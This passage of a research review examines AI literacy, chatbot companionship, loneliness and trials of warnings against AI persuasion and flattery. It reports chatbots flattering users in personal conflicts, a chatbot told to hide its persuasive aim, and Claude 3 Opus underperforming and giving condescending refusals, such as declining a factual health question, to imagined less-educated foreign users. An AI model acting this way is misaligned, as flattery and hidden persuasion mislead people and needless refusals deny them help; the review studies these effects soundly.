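- Odds at age 20: 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82
- Odds at age 60: 0.82 × 0.45 = 0.37
- Share at age 60: 0.37 ÷ (1 + 0.37) = 27%

The age difference is substantial, but more than a quarter of 60-year-olds would still have used AI for company. How much people used AI in general mattered more than age. Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought company or support from it.

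Surveys of teenagers have produced very different figures, mostly because their questions differed. Robb and Mann (2025) surveyed 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025 for *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a Common Sense Media report. A few months later, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers of the same ages for *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center report.

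| Survey | What counted | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Robb and Mann | Ever using an "AI companion" | 72% |
| Robb and Mann | Social interaction and relationships, including role-play and practising conversations | 33% |
| Robb and Mann | Emotional or mental health support | 12% |
| McClain and colleagues | Casual conversation | 16% |
| McClain and colleagues | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
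| Common Sense Media, ages 9 to 17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | About 32% |

The 72% figure shows that most teenagers had tried talking to an AI companion, not that most were looking for a friend. Robb and Mann told teenagers that AI companions were "like digital friends or characters" they could talk to whenever they wanted. The definition included chatting about their interests or "anything on your mind", and it covered ChatGPT when someone used it as a companion. A teenager who had talked to a cartoon character once, for ten minutes, would count. Of all the teenagers, 46% said they saw AI companions as a tool or program, and users' most common reasons for trying them were entertainment and curiosity.

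The two surveys' results matched on a narrower question. In both, 12% of teenagers had used AI for emotional support, although one question also mentioned advice and the other mental health. The match is reassuring because the surveys recruited people differently. McClain and colleagues used a panel that invites households at random. About a third of Robb and Mann's sample came from a panel without random recruitment, according to EMARKETER's *One-Third of Teens Use AI Companions for Social or Relational Purposes* (2025).

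The difference in the last row doesn't establish that emotional use nearly tripled within a year. In March 2026, Common Sense Media found that 37% of children who used any AI had used it to discuss their feelings or personal problems. Since 86% of children used AI, that is about 32% of all children. "Personal problems" is broad enough to include asking how to get out of a sleepover, which a child might not describe as receiving emotional support. The survey also asked how often children used AI for each purpose, so even very rare use counted. Real growth may explain part of the difference, but measuring how much would require asking the same question repeatedly over time.

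People who tried something once will also answer yes when asked if they have *ever* done it. In the UK sample, only about one in eight of those who had used AI for company in the past year did so daily. Among the American children, 5% said they would choose an AI chatbot first to talk about their feelings or personal problems, compared with 56% who would choose a trusted adult and 32% a friend.

Chatbot use also differs between ethnic groups in the United States. McClain and colleagues found that 21% of Black teenagers had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with 13% of Hispanic and 8% of White teenagers. Black teenagers were also the most likely to feel very or extremely confident using chatbots (37%, compared with 26% and 23%), but the survey did not test whether they knew more or less about AI than the other groups.

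The evidence on gender is mixed. Italian women used chatbots for leisure less often than men. McClain and colleagues found that US boys and girls generally used chatbots for the same kinds of tasks. Zhang and colleagues followed Character.AI users for a year and found that, after adjusting for earlier use, men later reported more companionship use than women (β = 0.20). The confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.38, so the true difference could be very small.

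### Loneliness and attachment

Loneliness is one of the more consistent differences between people who use AI for company and people who don't. In Common Sense Media's survey, 45% of AI users who felt lonely at least some of the time had discussed their feelings or problems with AI, compared with 31% of those who hardly ever or never felt lonely. The figures were 48% for children who found it hard to make friends and 31% for those who did not find it hard at all.

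Stronger signs of reliance were rarer but more concentrated among people who were lonely or struggled to make friends. Among AI users who found it hard to make friends, 22% agreed that AI sometimes understood them better than most people do, compared with 8% of those who made friends easily. An AI chatbot was the first choice for discussing feelings among 14% of children who often felt lonely and 3% of those who hardly ever or never did.

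Arthur Bran Herbener and Malene Flensborg Damholdt found a similar pattern among 1,599 students at 15 Danish high schools. Those who turned to chatbots for social support were lonelier and felt less supported by other people than students who did not use chatbots. In PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void*, Herbener stresses that the study cannot establish whether chatbots cause loneliness, because it surveyed the students only once. In Folk and Dunn's year-long survey of adults, feeling isolated and using chatbots each predicted the other.

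Lonely people may also differ in how close they become to a chatbot. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026), in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, surveyed 277 active users of AI companions, most of them recruited from online Replika communities. They asked about loneliness, emotional intimacy with the companion and attachment style, a person's usual way of handling closeness. Securely attached people are comfortable with closeness, avoidant people keep their distance, anxious people fear rejection and seek reassurance, and ambivalent people show both of these last two patterns.

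Lonelier users felt somewhat closer to their AI companion overall (β = 0.13), but the link depended on attachment. The table shows the change in intimacy for each one-point increase in loneliness, both measured on seven-point scales.

| Attachment style | Share of users | Change in intimacy | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 55% | −0.17 | 0.071 |
| Anxious | 18% | +0.10 | 0.258 |
| Ambivalent | 17% | +0.26 | 0.013 |
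| Avoidant | 10% | +0.37 | 0.021 |

The result for avoidant users is the most surprising, since they usually shy away from intimacy. Ciriello and colleagues suggest that an AI companion feels safe to these users because they control it and it can't reject them. That explanation would fit the pattern, but the avoidant group contained only about 28 people. According to the abstract, lonelier secure users were less intimate with their companions, but that result was not statistically significant. There is firmer evidence that the link between loneliness and intimacy differs between secure and insecure users.

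Everyone in the survey already had a companion, so it does not show that insecure people are more likely to start using one. It is also unclear who counted as insecure. The researchers say they split participants at the median, which should put about half in the high group for avoidance and half in the high group for anxiety, but their published shares are only 27% for avoidance and 35% for anxiety. Comparing these shares with the general population would therefore be risky.

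### Older adults who use companions

Younger people use AI for company more often, yet older users of AI companions seem more attached to them. Ciriello and colleagues found that intimacy rose with age (β = 0.27) and was linked more strongly to age than to loneliness. Zhang and colleagues found that older Character.AI users reported slightly more companionship use a year later (β = 0.12).

Both patterns can hold at once if older people need a stronger reason to start. A 20-year-old may try Character.AI because a friend sent a funny screenshot, while a 65-year-old who joins an online Replika community has probably gone to some trouble to find it. Older users in such surveys may therefore be unusually committed for their age. Ciriello and colleagues instead suggest that people come to prefer undemanding, emotionally meaningful relationships as they age. A survey that includes only users can't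 distinguish between these explanations.

"Older" is also relative in the intimacy survey. Participants were 37 on average, with a standard deviation of about 13 years, so few can have been over 65. The Guangzhou survey did cover older adults directly, and its results for loneliness were mixed.

### Where the two groups overlap

Among adults, those with low AI literacy and those who use chatbots for company seem to be largely different people. People over 65 rate their knowledge lowest and are the least likely to use a chatbot. Heavy AI users are the most likely to seek company from it, and people who use AI for more activities tend to rate their literacy higher (a correlation of 0.29 in the Italian survey). Adults who confide in chatbots may therefore be more confident about AI than average, though that confidence may be misplaced. A small group of isolated older users could still be an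 exception to this pattern.

The two groups overlap most clearly among teenagers and older children. Many use AI to discuss personal matters, and most did not know the official answers to two of three basic questions. Younger teenagers may also trust AI companions more than older ones do. Robb and Mann found that 27% of 13- and 14-year-olds trusted advice from AI companions quite a bit or completely, compared with 20% of 15- to 17-year-olds. However, younger children are less likely to confide in AI. Among AI users, 29% of 9- to 12-year-olds had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, compared with 48% of 16- and 17-year-olds.

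In Common Sense Media's survey, 65% of children failed to give the correct answer about whether AI can tell true from false, and about 32% had discussed feelings or problems with AI. The same children answered both questions, but the survey's main findings don't show how many belong to both groups. If the two were unrelated, the overlap would be about 21% of children (0.65 × 0.32). It could be anywhere from zero, if every child who confided in AI answered correctly, to 32%, if none of them did.

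There is least evidence about some of the people who might have the most to gain or lose. None of these surveys included children under nine. The Pew, Common Sense Media and Italian surveys break down their results by characteristics such as age, gender and income, but not by disability. One participant in the survey by Ciriello and colleagues wrote that her AI companion accepts her disability and "even pushes my wheelchair". Her comment shows what such a relationship can mean to someone, but not how common it is.

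Most of the samples also come from rich countries. Of the 16 countries Watanabe matched, Turkey had the lowest use of generative AI (17%) and the largest ratio between education groups, with 36% of highly educated people using it and 6% of people with little education. The donated ChatGPT conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan show that people there also include personal disclosures in practical requests. But people who donate conversations already use ChatGPT, so their conversations provide little evidence of how well the wider population understands it.

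The table summarises the evidence for each group. "Unknown" means that the surveys described here do not provide a figure.

| Group | AI literacy | Use of chatbots for company | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children aged 9 to 12 | Rate their knowledge lower than teenagers do | Less than teenagers, but 29% of AI users have discussed feelings or problems | One US survey, with no full literacy test |
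| Teenagers | Often wrong about AI's limits, even when confident | 12% for emotional support, more under broader definitions | Good for use, thin for literacy |
| Young adults | Highest self-ratings | More than older adults | Moderate, but literacy untested |
| Adults aged 65 and over | Lowest self-ratings | Probably less than younger adults | Moderate for self-ratings, weak for use for company |
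| People with little formal education | Unknown; less likely to use AI | Unknown | Good for general use only |
| Women | Smaller gain in self-rated literacy from training | Mixed results | Weak |
| Lonely people | Unknown | More than other people | Good for the association, weak for its cause |
| Insecurely attached people | Unknown | Closer to their AI companion when lonely; likelihood of starting unknown | Weak, from one survey of existing users |
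| Disabled people | Unknown | Individual accounts only | Very weak |
| People outside rich countries | Unknown | Personal disclosures in some ChatGPT conversations | Weak |

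## Whether low AI literacy makes the social risks worse

Most of the adults who know least about AI do not confide in it, but low AI literacy could still make chatbots more harmful to those who do. People who understand AI poorly might turn to chatbots more often, or be harmed more than others by the same amount and kind of use. Chatbots might also serve them worse, for example by giving less accurate answers to someone who writes in broken English.

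### Greater use, greater vulnerability and worse service

These routes call for different remedies. For example, suppose three towns each have 1,000 adults, and the harm is losing touch with a close friend through chatbot use. People in Northtown understand AI well, while people in Easttown and Westtown understand it poorly.

| Town | AI literacy | People who confide in a chatbot | Share of them harmed | People harmed |
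|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | High | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Easttown | Low | 400 | 5% | 20 |
| Westtown | Low | 100 | 20% | 20 |

A survey that recorded only literacy and lost friendships would get the same result in Easttown and Westtown. But Easttown's problem is that so many people confide in chatbots. If new social clubs reduced that number to 100, 5 people would be harmed instead of 20. The clubs would help Westtown much less, because no more people confide in chatbots there than in Northtown.

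Westtown needs something that lowers the risk to each user. If its people take flattery at face value, lessons about flattery might help. If the chatbot gives worse advice to people who write less fluently, the developer has to fix the chatbot.

The routes can also combine. If 400 people in a town confided in chatbots and 20% of them came to harm, the town would have 80 cases, 16 times as many as Northtown.

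### AI as magic

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) report four opinion surveys in which 64% to 74% of respondents predicted that people who know more about AI would want to use it more. They also asked 36 executives at a European insurance company which customers they would target with new AI products, and all chose those with higher AI literacy.

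Their main studies mostly found the opposite. One compared 27 countries, but its measure of literacy drew on AI job titles and programming activity, which reflect a country's AI industry more than what ordinary people know. The other six gave people a test with right and wrong answers. The table shows correlations calculated from the published statistics for five of these six. A negative correlation means that people with lower scores were more open to AI.

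| Participants | What the researchers asked | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Whether they would use AI for writing assignments | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | How often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Whether they preferred AI or a person for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | How they felt about AI products in general | −0.07 |
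| 1,099 online workers | Whether they preferred AI or a person for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about a tenth of the variation between people.

People with lower AI literacy scores rated AI as less capable than other people did and were more afraid of its effect on humanity. But they also agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems magical" and reported more awe. Tully and colleagues argue that people who do not know how AI can write a funny story without a sense of humour are more impressed that it can, and so keener to use it.

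The evidence for this explanation is uneven. Among the 1,006 US adults, seeing AI as magical accounted for roughly a fifth of the link between low scores and openness to AI. In the study of general attitudes, seeing AI as magical and feeling awe at it together accounted for most of the link, but the link was tiny.

The sixth study tested the explanation by varying the tasks. Its 1,006 participants said whether they would prefer a person or an AI to make the key decisions in ten tasks. Half of them considered tasks that seemed to need distinctly human qualities, and the other half considered tasks from the same fields that did not. For example, one task for the first group was writing an opinion piece for a news outlet, and one for the second was checking facts for a news outlet.

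People with lower AI literacy were keener on AI only for tasks that seemed to need human qualities. On those tasks, people who scored one standard deviation below average in AI literacy leaned about 0.35 points further towards AI than average scorers did, on a seven-point scale. On the other tasks, they leaned about 0.24 points further towards a person.

This reversal helps to explain why better-educated Europeans use generative AI more. Much everyday use is practical, and people who understand AI seem more willing than others to give it practical tasks. For example, a lawyer might use an assistant every day to summarise contracts but never consider using it to write her wedding speech. Education also differs from AI literacy, and graduates are more likely to have office jobs in which AI is useful.

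In the Italian survey, people who rated their own AI literacy higher used AI for more activities. This is also compatible with these results, because self-ratings barely correlate with test scores. People who feel competent could use AI more while people who test well use it less.

The study of past use fits this account less well. It covered practical tools, including writing assistants and note-taking apps, and low scorers still reported using them more. Careless answers might explain part of that result, since someone who clicks at random will fail test questions and also claim to use tools that most people rarely use. However, the researchers used an attention check, and the link remained when they adjusted for scores on a general knowledge test, which careless people would also fail.

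None of these studies asked about using AI for company. The closest tasks were recommending a romantic partner and suggesting what to do on a date. If Tully and colleagues are right, low literacy should matter a great deal for companionship, because few things seem to need human feelings more than friendship. But they measured literacy rather than changing it, so they cannot show that low literacy makes people more receptive. Using AI may also contribute to people's wonder at it. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, talking to a relationship-seeking AI made people more likely to believe that AI is conscious.

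### More harm from the same use

Researchers test whether AI literacy protects people who already use AI by checking whether the link between a risk factor and a bad outcome is weaker among those with higher literacy. Kong, Dong and colleagues (2026) did this in *From cognitive need to problematic use*, surveying 452 students at a Chinese university twice, four weeks apart. All the students used generative AI for their studies at least once a week.

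The risk factor was using AI to avoid difficult work. The outcome was problematic use, which the researchers measured with statements about, for example, struggling to put AI aside when other things needed attention. Students who used AI to avoid effort had more problematic use, but the link was weaker among those with higher AI literacy. With everything in standard deviations, the strength of the link was:

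- Low literacy (one standard deviation below average): 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42
- Average literacy: 0.30
- High literacy (one standard deviation above average): 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18

Kong and colleagues overstate their result when they write that high literacy "neutralized dependency risks". Among highly literate students, the link was less than half as strong as among the least literate and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.061). But an estimate of 0.18 with that *p*-value is still more compatible with a modest risk than with none.

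Although the researchers surveyed the students twice, they measured avoidance, literacy and problematic use all in the second survey, so they cannot establish which came first. The outcome was dependence on AI for coursework, which may have little to do with friendship.

A bigger problem is that students rated their own literacy, for example by saying how good they were at judging whether AI gives accurate information. Students who like to think of themselves as in control might rate their literacy high and their problems low, which could explain why literacy and problematic use were negatively correlated overall (−0.25). It less obviously explains why literacy weakened the link with avoidance, so the study is worth repeating with a proper test of literacy.

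Zhang and Sreepada (2026) came closer to the social risks in *Seeking With Sentiment*, surveying 900 US adults who used generative AI at least twice a week about their emotional attachment to it. People who felt more attached to AI also trusted it more, and this link was stronger among those with low AI literacy. Someone who feels close to a chatbot may therefore be more inclined to believe it if they know little about how it works.

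This study also relied on self-ratings of literacy. Because it surveyed people only once, it cannot show whether attachment leads people to trust AI or whether people become attached to an AI that has proved reliable. The researchers had also predicted that attachment would sway people less if they saw AI as risky, but the link between attachment and trust was stronger among those people.

Zhang and Sreepada asked about four kinds of information that people seek from AI: health, science, politics and personal advice, including advice on relationships. In their main findings, they report that literacy moderated the links between attachment and seeking health or political information. They do not mention a similar effect there for personal advice, the only one of the four directly concerned with relationships.

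Knowing more about AI might even make people less cautious with it. *Understanding Dual Pathways from AI Literacy to AI Reliance* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 508 people who used chatbots for health information and found that users with higher AI literacy were more inclined to rely on AI cautiously. But these users also saw AI as more transparent and so trusted it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more thoughtlessly. For example, a woman who knows that a chatbot can cite its sources may check them at first, find them sound and gradually stop checking. The survey questioned people only once, so it could not detect such a change.

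### Confidence without accuracy

If AI literacy protects people, those with more of it should be better at noticing when AI has misled them. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested a related skill, how well people judge their own performance when they work with AI.

In one study, 246 people answered 20 logic problems from a US law school admission test with ChatGPT open beside each problem. They had to send it at least one message about every problem before answering. They scored about three points higher than people in an earlier study who had worked without AI, but they overestimated their scores by about four points, so someone who got 13 right would typically have guessed 17.

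People with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge were also more confident. The pattern was the same in a second study of 452 people, which offered money for accurate self-assessment and included a group that did not use AI.

This does not establish that learning about AI makes people overconfident. The literacy questionnaire asked people to rate their own abilities, so the result may mean only that people who think highly of their AI skills also think highly of their test performance. Participants also filled it in after the logic problems, and believing they had done well with ChatGPT might have led some to rate their AI skills higher.

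The study is more useful as a warning about self-ratings. In the surveys by Kong and colleagues and by Zhang and Sreepada, people who rated their literacy highly seemed better protected, but they also reported their own problems, trust and behaviour. Fernandes and colleagues compared people's judgments with their actual scores and found that high self-ratings went with worse judgment. Confident people may really be safer from compulsive use but worse at assessing their own work, or they may have as many problems as anyone else and report fewer.

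*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies on problematic AI use, similarly describes a link between over-reliance on AI and both confidence in one's academic ability and self-reported critical thinking. The review treats this link as counterintuitive and suggests that the questionnaires may partly measure the same thing. For example, someone who agrees that they can handle any assignment may be thinking of how well they handle it with AI.

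A man who is sure he can spot flattery may likewise never ask whether a chatbot is siding with him in a quarrel with his sister. None of these studies tested this, and he would have no set of correct answers to check his judgment against.

### Worse answers for some users

A chatbot could also treat people differently depending on what it can infer about them. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested this in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* with GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3-8B. They put a short biography of an imaginary user before each multiple-choice question and checked whether the answer changed.

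Some biographies differed in several ways at once, such as education, hobbies and fluency in English. In one experiment, however, the researchers changed only the person's education and country. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 science questions that each model answered correctly. Refusals counted against the model.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
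|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was about 26 points lower for the imaginary Iranian user with little education than for the one with a lot. GPT-4 performed about equally well for all users in this experiment, although it did slightly worse for less educated users in another. Llama did worse with any biography than with none, and it answered the less educated American more accurately than the more educated one. The paper concludes that all three models underperform for less educated users, but in this comparison it was mainly Claude that did.

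Claude also refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users across the two question sets, compared with 3.6% of questions that came without a user biography. The researchers judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users condescending or mocking. In one case, an imaginary villager from Russia asked which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on. Claude replied that the question was unrelated to his interests, such as fishing, and suggested consulting a doctor.

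These results are mainly of historical interest now that developers have replaced all three models. The biographies were also caricatures. In one, a man from Texas explained that he "didn't get much schoolin'", which few people would tell a chatbot before asking a factual question. However, chatbots that remember past conversations can build a similar picture of a real user without a written biography.

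More recent work has looked at how people write. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real users' Chinese requests into several English versions each, ranging from very poor to excellent. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5.

The models rarely copied spelling or grammar mistakes into their replies. But when a request was poorly organised or used a limited vocabulary, the reply tended to have the same weakness. Requests that scored one point higher on an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, tended to get replies that were 0.04 to 0.14 points better. For comparison, replies from a model ten times as large were about 0.21 points better.

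Going from the worst to the best level on the most important aspect would therefore improve a reply by about 0.42 points (3 × 0.14), as much as making the model 100 times as large. But that aspect may be how fully the request develops its ideas, which had one of the two strongest effects. Someone who leaves out half of what they want will get a worse reply from a person too. Among pairs of requests with similar meanings, more fluent ones still generally got better replies, although better grammar did not help.

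The model's ratings are also imperfect, correlating at 0.55 with those of human judges. The model rated only the first reply, which a user could ask the chatbot to improve. The translations came from a model, and people learning English may make different mistakes.

People who write in a language other than English can also get worse replies. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew were consistently worse than those in English, Chinese and Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the model grading the answers was biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers originally written in English still scored higher.

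The newer studies show that the language and wording of a request affect the quality of the answer. They do not test whether current models give less accurate answers to people who say they had little schooling. Zhou and colleagues tested only open-weight models, so their study does not cover leading closed models such as GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

AI literacy does not directly cause these differences in reply quality. A computer scientist who writes poor English may get a worse reply than a novelist who knows nothing about AI. Literacy could matter afterwards, if the computer scientist recognises a weak reply and asks again while someone who knows less about AI accepts it. Zhou and colleagues could not observe this, because no users took part in their study.

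### Reliance on answers and ties to people

Most of this evidence concerns reliance on what AI produces, such as essays, facts and solutions to logic problems. Only Zhang and Sreepada measured an emotional bond, and it was with AI. None of the studies measured whether people with low AI literacy saw their friends less or felt lonelier because they used a chatbot.

Relying on AI for answers can still affect relationships because, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, it may replace everyday conversations. If low literacy makes someone more willing to ask AI for date ideas or a funny story for a party, they may ask a friend less often. Worse answers could also harm relationships. Zhou and colleagues included personal messages among their writing tasks, and a clumsy apology drafted by AI might not mend a friendship. But someone who gets poor replies from a chatbot may go back to asking friends.

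Studies of chatbots and loneliness have mostly asked whether characteristics other than AI literacy change the effect. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* examined how connected people were to others. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* examined support from family and friends, using three surveys. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* treated loneliness itself as the moderator. It also cites a large Japanese study in which the link between using AI companions and higher well-being was strongest among very lonely people.

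A study that links tested AI literacy to loneliness or social ties does not seem to exist yet, though the field is growing too quickly to be certain. Such a study would need many participants. Suppose that each extra standard deviation of chatbot use raises loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations among people of average literacy, and by 0.15 among people whose literacy is one standard deviation lower. Literacy then changes the effect by 0.05. A rough formula for the number of people needed to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference is:

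(2.8 ÷ 0.05)² = 3,136

By the same formula, a survey of 452 people, the size of the Chinese student study, could reliably detect only changes of about 0.13 or more. That is larger than the whole effect of chatbot use on loneliness in this example.

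## Experiments that inform, warn or train users

Researchers can give only some participants a warning or a lesson and compare what the groups do afterwards to test whether understanding AI protects people.

Researchers have looked for changes in users' test scores, perceptions of the system and behaviour, and any one of these can change without the others. For example, after a course on AI, the man who quarrelled with his sister over their mother's care might pass a quiz on sycophancy and call his chatbot biased, yet still wait for his sister to apologise.

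### Warnings about political persuasion

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) provides the best evidence that a warning can work. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, a chatbot tried to change participants' political views over at least three exchanges. Some participants, chosen at random, first read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue.

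In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 people each discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Across both experiments, the warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (confidence interval 37% to 60%).

The reductions were small, at 1.81 points in the first experiment and 3.23 points in the second, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053). Some participants in the second experiment also learned which side the chatbot would argue for. That reduced the change by 3.50 points, so the extra detail made little difference.

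The percentage reduction is harder to interpret than the reduction in points, because some of the change in views may not have been due to persuasion. The chatbot argued against each person's initial view unless that view was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one when asked again. Suppose views in the control group moved by 8 points but would have moved by 2 without any persuasion. A warning that prevented 4 points of change would have halved the total change but removed two thirds of the persuasion.

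The warning seems to have made people warier of the chatbot's arguments, but it did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI in general.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested which information makes a difference. They had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies and was told to hide that it was trying to persuade them. Everyone used the same chatbot, but the notice they saw varied.

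| Notice | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 509 | 12.6 |
| Label identifying the chatbot as AI | 494 | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The AI label had practically no effect, probably because it gave people no new information. In every group, 98% to 99% knew they had talked to an AI, and nearly a third of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. The instructions, by contrast, revealed the chatbot's goal and methods. People who read them argued back more in their minds and found the conversation more manipulative.

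Both studies measured views straight after a single conversation. People may stop noticing a warning they see every day, and neither study tested this.

### Warnings about flattery

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* reports a similar trial with a less encouraging result. 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated their actions as reasonable and justified. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either no label or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout.

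The first banner said only that the chatbot was AI, not human. The second warned that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being. The table shows how each banner changed people's answers compared with no label, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95% confidence intervals.

| Outcome | AI label | Warning about agreement | Warning about agreement and harm |
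|---|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the chatbot | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

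The two explicit warnings made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not significantly change what they thought about their own conflict. The experiment by Cheng and colleagues that labelled the same advice as human or AI had a similar result.

The live-chat experiment by Cheng and colleagues used the same two measures of judgment, so it helps show whether this trial could have detected a success as large as the one in the political experiments. A rough calculation from the live-chat experiment's confidence intervals suggests that, compared with a critical reply, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by about 0.63 standard deviations and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by about 0.26. A warning that halved those effects would change the first rating by about 0.32 and the second by about 0.13.

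The trial rules out a change of 0.32 in how strongly participants felt they were in the right, because none of the confidence intervals extends beyond 0.20. The evidence on repairing the relationship is weaker. The interval for the shorter warning reaches 0.17, so that warning could have halved the effect undetected. The longer warning almost certainly did not halve it, which makes it less likely that the shorter one did.

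A warning might lead people to use a chatbot less often even if it doesn't change the conversations they have with it. Participants who saw either explicit warning said they were less likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. If they acted on that, some might talk to a friend about their next quarrel instead. However, the effect was small, and the researchers did not track whether people returned.

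### Content, motive and measurement

These results differ partly because the warnings had different content. An AI label alone did not protect people from either persuasion or flattery. Warnings about persuasion worked when they gave people a reason to doubt the chatbot's motives. The warnings about flattery described a tendency to agree, which sounds more like politeness than manipulation.

The warnings also left room for people to see themselves as exceptions. Someone who feels sure that his sister is to blame can accept that chatbots agree with people who are wrong and still conclude that the warning doesn't apply to him. The researchers similarly suggest that people may recognise a bias in general but doubt that it affects them.

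What the user wants to believe may matter more. In the American experiments, the chatbot mostly argued against people's views, so heeding the warning let them keep those views. In the flattery trial, participants who heeded the warning had to consider that they might owe someone an apology. If this explanation is right, warnings mainly help people resist conclusions they dislike.

The evidence for it is mixed. The chatbot in the UK trial argued for its assigned policy whether or not the participant already agreed, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no evidence that the effect of revealing its instructions depended on people's initial support. But few people care as much about a planning policy as about their own innocence. The paper on flattery warnings also cites research finding that labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI caused in political discussions, which suggests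 that flattery is harder to counter even when the topic is politics.

Differences in measurement probably contributed too. The political experiments measured people's views before and after the chat, which makes a small effect easier to detect, while the flattery trial measured views of the conflict only afterwards. People who have just read about manipulation may also understate how much a chatbot influenced them, to avoid seeming gullible. But measurement can't explain everything, because the flattery trial was precise enough to rule out a halving of flattery's effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right.

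The studies also differed in where the warning appeared. Orchinik and Rand showed a paragraph before the conversation, whereas the flattery warnings were short banners that people may have ignored while typing. A better comparison would show the same warning before two kinds of conversation about a quarrel, one where the chatbot takes the user's side and one where it recommends an apology. If people resisted only the advice to apologize, the warning would have protected their pride but harmed the relationship.

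### Training people to question AI

A longer lesson might work even if a banner doesn't. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), people spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word in a text, imitated sample answers and chose between replies based on which would earn a higher reward. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

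The 274 participants then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money without naming a cause, and the third promoted certain hotels while helping people book a room. The money was imaginary, but the researchers asked people to treat it as real.

People who had done the training had 42% lower odds of giving in to the chatbot (odds ratio 0.58, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99). In the control group, 32.4% paid the chatbot that had no cause. If the overall reduction applied to that chatbot, the share would fall to about 22%. However, the interval is wide, and the true reduction could be close to zero.

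The training also raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy, from 51.4 to 55.2 on a ten-question version of the Meta AI Literacy Scale. But people with higher ratings were no better at resisting the chatbots, and a mediation analysis found no sign that the increase in ratings explained the training's effect. This fits the earlier evidence that such scales measure confidence more than knowledge.

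The useful part of the lesson may have been its material on persuasion. Participants saw examples of manipulation and, playing the role of the model, wrote persuasive messages about losing weight. They may have learned much the same thing as readers of Orchinik and Rand's short warning. Testing a version of the game without that material would show whether understanding how a model learns is enough.

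Trained participants also gave in less often to the charity and hotel chatbots, although the trial was too small to establish an effect for each chatbot separately. A lesson that makes people resist every request could also lead them to reject good advice.

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, found signs of this drawback. They gave 36 Estonian secondary school students eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggested solutions, half of which were wrong. Beforehand, one group read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, which took about four minutes. The other group read only a brief introduction.

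| | Longer text | Brief introduction | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 48.7% | 55.9% | 0.236 |
| Correct suggestions rejected | 36.8% | 19.1% | 0.025 |

Students who had read the longer text felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but they did not become significantly better at spotting its mistakes. Instead, they rejected nearly twice as many correct answers.

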